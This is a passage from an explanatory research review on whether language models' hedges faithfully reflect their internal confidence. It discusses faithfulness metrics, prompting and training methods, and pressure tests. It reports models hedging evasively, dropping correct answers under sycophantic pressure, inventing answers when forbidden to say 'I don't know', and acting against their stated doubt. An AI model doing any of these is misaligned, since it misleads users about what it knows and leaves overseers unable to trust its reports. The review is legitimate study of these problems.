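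*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) uses a revised score called cMFG* because a model's confidence often falls within a narrow range, which leaves some of the ten bins empty or nearly empty. cMFG* averages only over the range the model uses. For single-claim answers, this lets a model that always hedges to the same degree score even higher. If the model's confidence is spread evenly between 0.6 and 1, a fixed decisiveness of 0.8 differs from it by only 0.1 on average and scores 0.9.

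### Measuring dependence instead of the gap

What makes a constant hedge useless is that it doesn't depend on the model's confidence. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of dependence. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued that a liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. The measure compares the probability a model privately assigns to a statement with whether it asserts that statement to a user:

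Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

The index is 0 when a model's claims follow its beliefs perfectly and 1 when the two are unrelated. A model that consistently asserts the opposite of what it believes also scores 0, because its claims still depend on its beliefs. Liang and colleagues report that training on human feedback raised the index.

The Bullshit Index was designed for yes-or-no claims, but the same idea works for hedges if we correlate decisiveness with confidence. The table compares this correlation with cMFG for five invented models whose confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1.

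| Decisiveness of each claim | cMFG | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to confidence | 1.00 | 1 |
| Half of confidence | 0.75 | 1 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.75 | None |
| Always 1 | 0.50 | None |
| One minus confidence | 0.50 | −1 |

The model that expresses half its internal confidence and the model that always expresses 0.5 have the same cMFG. A regular user could learn to interpret the first model's hedges, because stronger wording still means more confidence, but could learn nothing from the second model's constant hedge. Correlation alone would give the first model a perfect score, even though it understates its confidence in every claim. To detect evasive hedging, a study should report both the correlation and the average signed gap between expressed and internal confidence.

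A shuffle test does a similar job when a study reports only cMFG. It randomly reassigns the hedges to the answers and recalculates the score. If a model's hedges follow its confidence, its real score will be higher than the shuffled one. A constant hedge scores 0.75 with or without shuffling.

### Evasive answers that escape the score

If a model declines a question, there is no claim to score, so Yona and colleagues leave the question out of the average. The models they tested declined 1% of questions with the ordinary prompt and 10% when told to hedge if uncertain. Those rates are low, but a model that declined 90 questions out of 100 would still get a perfect average if its wording matched its confidence on the other ten. Researchers would have to report the share of declined questions next to the score, and check whether the model could have answered them.

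Evasion by changing the subject is harder to catch, because the response still contains a claim to score. Suppose a user asks which argument about eating meat is better, and the model flatly answers "Thoughtful people disagree about eating meat" in every run. Its confidence, decisiveness and faithfulness would all be close to 1, even though it hadn't said which argument was better.

Vague answers score higher because fewer alternatives contradict them. Suppose a model answers "What is the largest US city?" 20 times and names Los Angeles in nine runs, New York in seven and Chicago in four. "Los Angeles", stated without hedging, has a confidence and a faithfulness of 0.45. "A coastal city" conflicts only with Chicago, so it scores 0.80. "A city of over a million people" conflicts with none of the answers, so it scores 1.

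Weighting all confidence levels equally removes much of this advantage. When Yona and colleagues told models to give less specific answers if they were unsure, cMFG stayed between 0.51 and 0.54. The models still stated everything without hedging, and a model that does this scores about 0.5 as long as each confidence bin contains some answers. Vagueness therefore mainly distorts the scores of individual answers and simple averages.

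A model can also usefully express doubt by being less specific. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme propose replacing "possibly Los Angeles" with a broader claim that the model can make confidently. Their method samples many answers, groups those with the same meaning and starts with the most common group. It then adds the groups closest in meaning, one batch at a time. A language model writes a claim that covers the chosen answers and excludes the rest. To determine how broad the claims must be to keep errors below a chosen rate, the method uses questions with known answers and a statistical technique called conformal prediction.

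A 7-billion-parameter model became more factually accurate than GPT-4o on a difficult question set by answering less specifically. Its broader claims didn't always fit the intended answers. For 53 questions, an annotator listed every answer that each claim allowed, and the lists matched the sets of intended answers with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.91.

To detect evasive vagueness, a faithfulness test based on this method would have to check whether a claim is broader than the model's own range of answers. If the model's answers vary between Los Angeles and New York across runs, "a coastal city" is a fair summary. If it names New York in every run, using the same phrase withholds an answer, as Grice's "Somewhere in the South of France" would if the speaker knew the town.

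### Can a prompt make hedges faithful?

The 2024 experiments covered five models and two question sets. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended them to 16 models and ten datasets, including mathematics, science and common-sense reasoning. With no instruction to hedge, the models' average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. The best of four simple hedging prompts, chosen separately for each dataset, raised the range to 0.50–0.62. Across datasets, 14 of the 16 models showed no statistically reliable correlation between decisiveness and confidence.

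Some of the lowest scores may be poor measures of wording. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.00 on one dataset and Tülu 3 70B scored 0.13 on another, although models that mostly sound certain should get about 0.5. A likely explanation is the empty bins that Gani and colleagues describe. When a confidence level has no answers, the score depends on how the calculation treats that level.

*MetaFaith* also introduces a family of system prompts. The most successful kind tells the model that it is highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and gives it examples of hedging language. The table shows average cMFG on PopQA for four models. It also includes results for a version of the prompts that keeps the hedging examples but drops the description of self-awareness. The table gives both figures where the results depended on which model wrote the prompts.

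| Model | Simple hedging prompt | Hedging examples only | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues conclude that the description of self-awareness is crucial. It helped every model, but the hedging examples alone account for between half and three quarters of the gain. A model that hedged everything at 0.5 could score 0.75, and none of the scores exceeds that. The prompts might have led the models to match their hedges to their confidence or just to hedge more, and cMFG can't distinguish the two. Human annotators preferred the new responses 83% of the time, but they could have done so without knowing the models' confidence.

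### Training a model on its own disagreements

In a method they call *Faithful Uncertainty Tuning*, Eikema and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and estimated the model's confidence in each answer from the other nine. They then added a hedge to each answer to match that confidence and trained the model on the results. The hedges came from a fixed scale, on which "possible" covers confidence from 0.4 to 0.55, "likely" from 0.55 to 0.7, and "certain" everything above 0.9. The training needs no answer key because the aim is to change only how the model words its answers.

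In the more successful version, another language model worked the hedge into the sentence. The three open models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, then scored 0.71, 0.79 and 0.78 on PopQA, compared with 0.55 to 0.59 when prompted to hedge. Adding "It is likely" or a similar phrase after the answer worked less well, with scores from 0.59 to 0.73. The 13-billion-parameter model also scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two question sets it had not been trained on. However, its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points across the three sets.

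A score of 0.78 is only slightly above the 0.75 for constant hedging, but this model used the whole range of hedges. If it had used the same mix of hedges regardless of its confidence, it would have scored about 0.63 (with each hedge taken at the midpoint of its range and confidence levels weighted equally). The difference between 0.63 and 0.78 is good evidence that the model's hedges follow its confidence.

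Even so, faithful wording can be strange. The trained model described 34% of its PopQA answers as "impossible" and another 20% as "almost impossible". Asked who directed *Two of Us*, it answered, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." A reader would take this as a denial, but Elsley was the model's best guess. Someone with so little confidence in any name would normally say "I don't know", but the faithfulness score would exclude that answer while giving credit for the model's sentence.

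Liu, Caciularu and colleagues avoid training on hedge words altogether. Their model learns to attach a confidence number to each sentence, and a second model later turns the numbers into hedges. The training rewards numbers that match the consistency of repeated answers, and it also rewards correct answers and factual calibration. In addition, the model predicts what share of its confidence numbers will be close to the sampled ones. A response whose faithfulness is above average for its group counts for more in training if this prediction is accurate:

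weight = 1 + [1 − (predicted share − actual share)²]

The weight ranges from 1 for the worst possible prediction to 2 for an accurate one. The method reportedly improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning and worked on ten tasks after training on one dataset. Because the conversion to words is separate, a developer can change the style of the hedges without retraining the model.

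A model can give an unfaithful hedge because it is bad at putting probabilities into words, even when it has the right number. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, July 2026) gave nine models simulated predictions and asked them to choose from seven phrases such as "likely" and "very unlikely". The models usually chose the same phrase for the same input, but their phrases often didn't follow the order of the probabilities. Giving them the exact probability, so that they only had to put it into words, did not fix the problem. Most of the models were small, though they included GPT-5.4.

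### Do models have their own meanings for hedge words?

The studies so far interpret hedges as human readers would. But a model might use "perhaps" for claims it is nearly sure of, and if it did so consistently, a user could learn what it means by the word. Liu and Cohan tested this possibility on 13 models and 11 datasets in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (May 2026).

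Their measure, *marker internal confidence*, is a model's average confidence in the sentences where it uses a given hedge. For example, if a model writes "perhaps" in three sentences on a dataset and its confidence in them is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the marker internal confidence of "perhaps" on that dataset is 0.8. The absence of a hedge also counts as a marker.

These averages were fairly stable within one dataset. An average calculated on one set of questions differed from the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge by 0.08 to 0.16. When the new sentences came from a different dataset, the difference rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. A model's confidence when it uses "perhaps" therefore depends partly on the subject.

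The hedges also differed little from one another. Liu and Cohan measured their spread with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. It ranged from 0.08 for two recent Gemini models to 0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B. With a mean of 0.8, a coefficient of 0.08 means a standard deviation of only 0.06, so "possibly" and "almost certainly" would signal nearly the same confidence.

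Liu and Cohan argue that a narrow range of confidence can't explain this, because confidence on most tasks ran from near 0 to near 1. But a few doubtful answers are enough to produce a wide range, even if the model is confident about nearly everything else. The low figures for the strongest models may therefore partly reflect how rarely those models were in doubt.

The order of the hedges seemed more consistent. For most models, the hedge that went with the highest confidence on one dataset tended to do so on others, with rank correlations of 0.68 or more. But much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B. A user can learn more from whether these two models hedge than from which hedge they choose.

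They also tested four models with a system prompt of the *MetaFaith* kind, which is designed to make hedges more faithful. The coefficient of variation fell in all four (from 0.29 to 0.13 in Llama 3.1 8B, for example), which means the hedges became harder to tell apart. This supports the suspicion that such prompts raise cMFG partly by making models hedge more overall.

### The result depends on how confidence is measured

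These results all rely on an estimate of intrinsic confidence, usually based on repeated answers. Estimating it is harder for models that reason at length before answering, because their reasoning can take a different path each time. Gani and colleagues therefore compared three estimates on the same reasoning. One combined the model's internal activations with its output probabilities, and another used output probabilities alone. For the third, they restarted the reasoning at up to 20 points, generated ten continuations from each and counted how many were consistent with the original next step.

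The table gives averages for two models, one on graduate-level science questions and the other on olympiad mathematics.

| | Decisiveness | Confidence from activations | Confidence from probabilities | Confidence from repeated samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, science | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, mathematics | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.73 |

QwQ-32B hedged far too much on the science questions according to the activation-based estimate, but its average wording was about right according to the other two. For DeepSeek-R1-8B, the output probabilities suggest too much hedging, while the other estimates suggest too little. Whether a model is judged to hedge evasively could therefore depend entirely on which estimate is used.

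Scale accounts for part of the disagreement. Gani and colleagues convert output probabilities into a confidence between 0 and 1 by dividing a raw score by 8 and capping the result at 1. A different divisor would have changed the gap between confidence and decisiveness without any change in the model's behaviour. A correlation is less sensitive to the divisor, which affects it only when some scores are capped.

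The decisiveness scores here also apply to the reasoning, not the final reply. A "maybe" halfway through a calculation may only mean the model is trying out an idea. To show that a user received an evasive answer, a study would have to score the reply itself.

### Faithful to its beliefs or calibrated to the facts?

A perfect faithfulness score does not settle whether a model's hedges should reflect its beliefs or its chance of being right. Suppose a model has learned from bad advice on internet forums and answers in all 20 runs that butter is a good treatment for burns. A flat "Yes, put butter on it" is perfectly faithful. If the model's first-aid answers are right only 30% of the time, a calibrated reply would be "I think so, but I'm really not sure". That reply has a decisiveness of 0.3 and the model's confidence is 1, so its faithfulness is 0.3 and the safer answer looks evasive by this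 measure.

Yona and colleagues defend faithfulness with a similar case, a model trained on conspiracy channels. They argue that hedging a falsehood the model has high confidence in would misrepresent its internal state. They also point out that calibration requires a model to distinguish its wrong claims from its correct ones. A model that can't do this has to hedge everything equally to be calibrated, as Model A did, which makes the hedges useless. However, a model can in principle always access its intrinsic uncertainty.

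One objection is that a person with a burn wants to know what works, not what the model believes. Eikema and colleagues concede that their training does not stop a model from being "confidently wrong". They think earlier training or looking facts up should make the model's beliefs accurate, while their method should make it report those beliefs faithfully.

*MetaFaith* provides some evidence that improving factual calibration can make a model's wording less faithful to its own confidence. Two methods designed to improve factual calibration lowered cMFG, the paper's measure of faithfulness, from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. Those scores are suspiciously low, because no fixed wording can score below 0.5 when all confidence levels are represented. A third method, which adjusts confidence with a single learned parameter, raised faithfulness in some tests and lowered it in others. The two goals are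 therefore different, but this experiment is weak evidence that improving one harms the other.

The case of the sincere falsehood also assumes that repeated answers reveal what a model believes. A model might recommend butter in all 20 answers out of habit, yet consistently give the advice a 30% chance of being right when asked. Its hedge would then reflect a doubt that didn't show up in those answers. This is possible in principle, because one measure of confidence can miss information that a model holds about its own errors, as Damani and colleagues found with stated percentages.

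Faithfulness is a better target than calibration for detecting evasion, because a model that hedges an answer it has low confidence in isn't being evasive, whether or not the answer is true. Calibration matters more when deciding whether to act on an answer. The two agree when the model's intrinsic confidence is calibrated.

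## Does the stated doubt hold when the model is pushed or has to act?

Repeated sampling estimates a model's confidence by asking the same question again under the same conditions. Researchers can also change the conditions by challenging the answer, forbidding hedging or penalising mistakes. Real doubt should change with relevant evidence but not with mere insistence, and it should affect what the model does. But many models change their answers so easily under pressure that an answer obtained by pushing is poor evidence of what the model favoured before.

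### What each response would show

Suppose a chatbot answers the painkiller question with "It may be fine". If the user adds "I have kidney disease", the answer should change, because that fact affects the risk. If the user only writes "Come on, just tell me", the message adds no information about the medicines, so the model's confidence should stay the same. Its wording may still change, since the user has now asked for a best guess, and "If I had to choose, yes, but I'm not sure" would fit the original doubt.

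| Response to the test | Likely explanation | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the same firm answer whichever way the user leans | The model had an answer, and its hedge understated its confidence | It defaults to "yes" on questions of this kind |
| Agrees with whatever the user suggests | Compliance, which reveals neither doubt nor evasion | It is unsure and treats the user's opinion as evidence |
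| Keeps the hedge under pressure but drops it when given good evidence | Real doubt | It repeats the evidence without weighing it |
| Keeps the hedge even when given decisive evidence | A habit or policy of hedging | It has misread the evidence |
| Claims to be unsure but acts as if certain | The stated doubt does not guide its decisions | The task made mistakes seem harmless |

A challenge can carry some evidence, though. Suppose users object three times as often to wrong answers as to right ones. If a model was 90% sure, its odds of being right start at 9 to 1, and an objection cuts them to 3 to 1, or 75%. It should keep its answer but sound less certain. If it was 60% sure, its odds fall from 3 to 2 down to 1 to 2, or 33%, and it should reconsider. A model that handles challenges sensibly should therefore change its doubtful answers more readily than its confident ones.

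### Challenges without evidence

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. After each answer, whether right or wrong, they replied "Are you sure?" in one conversation and "You are wrong!" in another. The table shows how many right answers became wrong and how many wrong answers became right.

| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": lost / corrected | "You are wrong!": lost / corrected |
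|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 / 7 | 14 / 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 / 6 | 30 / 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 / 10 | 93 / 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 / 12 | 14 / 18 |

GPT-5.2 lost 54% of its right answers when asked "Are you sure?" but only 23% when told "You are wrong!". Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, losing 7% when asked and 71% when told. Both challenges followed the same initial answers, so the difference must come from how each model reacts to the phrase rather than from how doubtful those answers were.

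The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 100. Saadat and Nemzer added the rating to a model's score if the answer was right and subtracted it if the answer was wrong. This score largely follows accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro got 13,795 points and would have got 13,800 by rating every answer 100. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way most, but their totals show that they were more confident when they were right. GPT-5.2's 8,543 points are possible only if its average confidence was at least 29 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same arithmetic gives a gap of at least 24 points. Both models' ratings therefore contained useful information about which answers were right, yet the models abandoned many of the right ones.

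The benchmark doesn't count wrong answers that changed into different wrong answers, so it can't show whether models changed doubtful answers more readily. That would require comparing the confidence in each answer with whether it changed.

Lee and Chowdhary (2025) made that comparison in *AssertBench*, pushing models in both directions. They gave seven models 2,000 true statements from a fact-checking dataset, each in three versions, with the user claiming to know that the statement was correct, claiming to know that it was incorrect, or claiming not to know. Compared with the neutral version, o3-mini's accuracy rose by over 35% when the user was right and fell by nearly 30% when the user was wrong.

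In most models, higher confidence in the neutral version predicted that the verdict would hold. o3-mini averaged about 89% confidence on statements where its verdict held and 71% where it switched to match the user. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the difference was only 81% to 78%, and GPT-4o-mini was less confident where its verdict held (71%) than where it switched (76%).

Most of the models were also steadier on statements they had misjudged in the neutral version. Lee and Chowdhary compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know less are more certain. But they measured only whether the two pressured verdicts agreed. A model that misjudged a statement at first and then judged it correctly under both kinds of pressure would count as steady, even though its verdict had changed.

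Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, chose claims that no model should doubt, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth is round. Over up to 20 turns, they appealed to friendship, argued that the model merely repeats its training data, and used its earlier concessions against it. They offered no evidence against the claims. All eight of the October 2025 models eventually gave way, typically within three to eight turns. Some of the eight successors tested in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted the appeals to friendship but yielded to arguments about whether a model can know anything.

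Sokol and colleagues counted a model as failing if it endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgement in any of five runs. They report no failure rates, so their results show that models can give way but not how often they do. One of the prompts tells the model to state the falsehood plainly with "no caveats", and Sokol and colleagues acknowledge that a model that does so may only be following an instruction. If a user can get a model to assert that 2 + 2 = 5, that is not evidence that the model was uncertain about arithmetic beforehand.

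### Forbidding "I don't know"

An independent experimenter asked eight models questions about invented places, such as "What is the capital of Zynthoria?" The right response is to decline to answer. When the system prompt told the models to try to answer even if uncertain, they declined 90.7% of the time. When it demanded direct answers and told them not to say "I don't know", the rate fell to 64.7%. When it ordered them to answer "without exception", the rate fell to 53.7%.

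Zynthoria has no capital, so pressure could not have uncovered hidden knowledge. The models made up answers because the prompt required them. A researcher who applied the same pressure to a real question could make the serious mistake of treating a made-up answer as a concealed belief.

The exact figures are less certain than this point. The prompt that caused the largest drop both banned "I don't know" and demanded direct answers, so the ban may not explain the whole drop. The average also combines very different results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented nothing even when ordered to answer without exception, while Llama 3.3 70B declined 98.3% of the time with no pressure and 31.1% of the time under that order. One model contributed only 70 responses, compared with 720 from each of the others. A pattern-matching program and an LLM judge agreed only moderately on the grading, with a kappa of 0.40.

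An AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 also conducted the experiment, and that model did best in it. The main grading was automatic and used no language model, which leaves less room for favouritism. A similar drop of 21.5 points appeared with invented drugs, legal cases and hardware, but there the two graders agreed barely more than they would by chance.

### Betting on an answer

A model that doubts its answer should decline to give it when the penalty for being wrong is high. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the kind of scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, which deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only when it is at least 91% sure.

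Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 100 barely changed how often the models declined. The table shows results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are scaled to the penalty size, and a model that declined every question would score 0.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit its confidence | Score | Score if it had followed its confidence |
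|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

GPT-5 nano's confidence averaged about 51%, but it accepted bets that required at least 91% confidence. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

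The models admitted doubt and committed anyway, which is nearly the opposite of evasion. This doesn't prove that the doubt was false, because points mentioned in a prompt may have little influence on a model that learned to answer everything. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's internal probability might fit its decisions better than its stated confidence does, in which case the stated doubt would be misleading.

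Other experiments have found a closer link between confidence and action. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. Confidence measured in the first round predicted which questions the models declined in the second, and its effect was roughly ten times as large as those of the other factors tested. Gemma 3 27B also abstained less often when the researchers shifted its activations towards high confidence and more often when they shifted them towards low confidence. However, they found the direction for these shifts by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred an answer over abstaining with questions where it preferred one only slightly. The direction may therefore partly represent willingness to answer rather than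 confidence in the answer.

The two sets of results are compatible. A model can decline the questions it is least sure of without declining more questions when the penalty for a wrong answer rises. The prompts also differed, since Kumaran and colleagues warned their models that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

### Does acting on doubt make it genuine?

A model's stated doubt may predict its actions but have little to do with whether its answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence. The models learned only afterwards that they could either show the answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Across eight combinations of model and test, confidence stated on a labelled scale predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, with a median AUROC difference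 of 0.13. For confidence based on output probabilities, the median difference was 0.02.

That gap could arise if the models abstained whenever their stated confidence fell below some level. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with the output probabilities. The remainder still predicted abstention but barely predicted errors. He concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects readiness to commit to an answer.

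A model that is reluctant to commit could report low confidence and then abstain for reasons unrelated to the quality of its answer. Because its words and actions agree, it would pass a test of whether it acts on its stated doubt, even though it is being evasive. To count as real doubt, the low confidence should also show up elsewhere, for example in disagreement among repeated answers.

Models also often fail to act on their doubt. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models know their own abilities, reports that models with better-than-chance self-knowledge failed to act on it in 56.2% of cases in their weak subjects. Requests for help are also a questionable measure of doubt. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports that models ask for help even when doing so is certain to lower their score, so a request may reflect a habit of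 asking more than doubt about the particular answer.

### When a forecast comes with impressive data

A model has good reason to decline an unpredictable question, so such questions can test whether irrelevant information makes it answer anyway. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin toss. A model could give a probability, search the web, or tell the client that nobody could know. Models gave a probability in only 6.5% of responses to the bare question, but in 14.8% when shown two past prices and 54.0% when shown a full panel of genuine market indicators. When the panel belonged to a different company, the figure was 3.5%.

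A separate experiment with 24 market events tested whether the panel's figures had to be correct for the models to answer. The models gave a probability 24.5% of the time with a small panel, 37.6% with a full genuine panel, and 36.8% with a full panel whose figures all came from another date. Correct figures therefore did not explain why the models answered more often with a full panel. But the models could not detect the substitution, so even a perfect forecaster would have treated the two full panels alike.

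Aggarwal counts any probability as "commitment", even 52%, which makes the change sound larger than it was. If only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50% count, the 54.0% falls to 7.5%. About six in seven of these answers therefore stayed fairly close to even odds, and an answer that close to even odds doesn't hide doubt. The panel mostly changed whether the models would give a number at all, since their average distance from 50% grew only from 4.7 to 7.7 points.

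The forecasts were still slightly worse than saying "50%" every time, with a Brier score of 0.281 against 0.250. An unlucky period in the market may partly explain this, because there were only 40 cases and the models usually agreed with one another.

Aggarwal ruled out some simpler explanations. On questions that the same kind of panel could answer, the models almost always replied and were almost always right, so they could read the data. Telling them to judge first whether the share-price question was knowable cut commitment from 54.0% to 10.2%, while a general instruction of the same length cut it only to 47.6%. But the more effective instruction also hinted that the question might be unknowable, so the models may have taken that judgement from the prompt instead of reaching it themselves.

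The effect also varied by model. In the experiment with false panels, three Claude models accounted for nearly all the change, while four models never gave a probability and three almost always did.

### Do the model's answers fit together?

Researchers also check a model's estimates without pushing it or knowing the right answers. They ask about related quantities in separate conversations, so that the model can't adjust one answer to match another. For example, a genus of birds can't contain more species than the family it belongs to, and a family can't contain more than its order. If a model's estimates break this rule, at least one of them is wrong. In a small informal test of six models on bird groups, some models gave estimates that broke it.

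The same approach works with probabilities. The chance that a claim is true and the chance that it is false must add up to 100%. A model that always answers "50%" passes this check, just as it can have a calibration error of zero, but it fails when there are three possibilities. If exactly one of three candidates will win and the model gives each a 50% chance, the total is an impossible 150%.

Contradictory estimates may only show that a model is bad with numbers. A better test for evasion is to compare its answers to a direct question and an indirect one. Suppose a model writes "It's hard to say" when asked whether two medicines are safe together, but when asked indirectly, it consistently estimates that they would harm 2 adults in 1,000. The estimate may be wrong, but the model left a fairly definite view out of its direct answer.

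### Compliance or a hidden belief?

The main objection to pressure tests is that they may create the answers they seem to uncover. If a model outputs "yes" after a user insists, "yes" may already have been its more likely answer, or the model may just be complying with the user. The same objection applies to tests that force models to choose a side on political questions.

The most useful control is to push the model equally hard towards each answer, including a wrong one. The table gives invented figures for two models that hedge when nobody pushes them.

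| | Says yes when pushed towards yes | Says yes when pushed towards no | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 95% | 85% | 90% | 10 points |
| Model D | 95% | 10% | 52.5% | 85 points |

A test that pushed only towards "yes" couldn't distinguish these models. Model C gives the same answer whether it is pushed towards "yes" or "no", which suggests that it had an answer before it was pushed. Model D mostly follows the user. The difference between a model's results under the two kinds of pressure measures compliance, and their average roughly indicates which way the model leans.

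*AssertBench* comes closest to this design, but it uses only true statements, so a model that tends to call everything true would look steadfast. Adding matching false statements would expose that bias. *AssertBench* also requires a verdict from the start, while *Certainty robustness* and *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* begin with an answer the model has already given. All three test how well a model sticks to a definite answer under pressure. To test for evasion, researchers would need to start with hedged replies and estimate the model's confidence before applying pressure.

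Questions with no answer provide a second control. If a model names the capital of Zynthoria, an invented country, as readily as it gives a verdict on the painkillers, the verdict is weak evidence of a belief. Repeating the test with the options in a different order also helps, because a model that is guessing or favors the first option is less likely to give the same answer again.

The format should leave the model room to reason. Aggarwal trained a small model to decline unpredictable questions and found that it did worse when the prompt asked for only a decision and a probability. Across 11 versions of the model, accuracy on answerable questions was 46% to 78% in that format, compared with 89% to 99% for the main versions when the prompt allowed reasoning. Demanding a one-word answer could therefore change the answer. The format should also let the model say that it has a view but won't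 share it, so that declared neutrality isn't recorded as doubt.

Resistance to pressure also needs careful interpretation. Sokol and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI and Anthropic trained models not to agree excessively with users, but they can't tell whether this caused the improvement they saw. Such training might help a model defend a correct answer, but it could equally help it hold on to an evasive one. Keeping a hedge under pressure is better evidence of real doubt if the same model drops the hedge when shown good evidence.

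## Can the model build on a conclusion it would rather avoid?

A carry-forward test is less intrusive than insisting on an answer, because the model reaches the conclusion through its own reasoning. A model that evades the conclusion might state it in one reply and ignore it in the next.

The idea comes from Benjamin Ross Hoffman's 2026 blog post *Ideologies Embed Taboos Against Common Knowledge Formation*, which proposes that a model can follow an argument and state its conclusion, yet fail to use that conclusion as a premise. The model then produces filler, contradicts itself or goes back to the standard view. One reader of the post compared taboos against reaching a conclusion with taboos against reasoning from it.

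### Missiles and chicken

Hoffman's evidence is a handful of informal conversations. He held some of them on the day the United States and Israel struck Iran and Iran fired missiles at US bases in the Gulf states, and he asked Claude and Grok, xAI's chatbot, about the Iranian strikes. By his account, Claude's own analysis indicated that the targets were military and that inaccurate missiles and falling debris from interceptions caused the civilian damage. When the discussion required treating this conclusion as background, Claude made an unsupported claim and added a paragraph of filler. For several turns, Grok both affirmed and denied in the same reply that the targets were "exclusively" military. ChatGPT immediately gave the answer that the other two eventually reached.

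Hoffman says he began with the impression that Iran was hitting civilian sites on purpose, so he thinks any influence he had on the models worked against the conclusion they reached. This doesn't establish whether the conclusion was true. The evidence was limited on the day of the strikes, and a careful analyst might also have hesitated to build on that conclusion.

In the other case, ChatGPT had trouble recommending that a cook take poultry off the heat below 165°F, even after Hoffman supplied official data showing that lower temperatures kill as many bacteria if the meat stays at them longer. When Hoffman took it through the calculation step by step, it accepted 145°F as safe with a threefold margin. But it drifted back towards 160–165°F with each new turn unless Hoffman kept referring back to the calculation.

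### Was 145°F the right answer?

The poultry case is useful because anyone can check the conclusion. The US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) lists how long meat must stay at each internal temperature to cut *Salmonella* by a factor of ten million. The table below gives the range of times in FSIS's *Time-Temperature Tables for Cooking Ready-to-Eat Poultry Products* for meat with 1% to 12% fat.

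| Internal temperature | Chicken | Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| 145°F | 8.4–13 minutes | 10.5–13.8 minutes |
| 150°F | 2.7–4.2 minutes | 3.7–4.9 minutes |
| 160°F | 13.7–16.9 seconds | 25.6–26.9 seconds |
| 165°F | under 10 seconds | under 10 seconds |

So chicken can be safe at 145°F, but only if it is held there long enough. Hoffman's summary includes the threefold margin but not the holding time. If the margin meant tripling the time in the table, the chicken would have to stay at 145°F for 25 to 39 minutes. A cook who took it off the heat on reaching 145°F couldn't be sure that the coldest part had stayed at that temperature long enough.

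The tables also apply only under certain conditions. FSIS (2021) wrote the current version for meat processors, who must control humidity and how fast the meat warms up, because *Salmonella* can become more heat-tolerant on a drying surface. Cooking in a sealed bag meets the humidity condition, but roasting a small chicken uncovered in a home oven may not. For home cooks, FSIS's *Temperature Rules!* gives a single temperature for chicken and turkey, 165°F, at which the holding time hardly matters.

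These tables are easy to misuse. FSIS warns that some processors had used the beef times to cook poultry. At 140°F, the required time is 12 minutes for beef but 29 minutes for chicken with 7% fat. Stopping at 12 minutes would cut the bacteria in the chicken by a factor of only about 500.

Hoffman is therefore right that safety depends on time as well as temperature, and a model that had accepted this should not keep treating 165°F as the only safe figure. But 165°F would still be sensible advice for someone who can't control the holding time. We would need the exact wording of each later question to tell whether ChatGPT dropped its conclusion or applied it cautiously.

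### The objections, and Hoffman's replies

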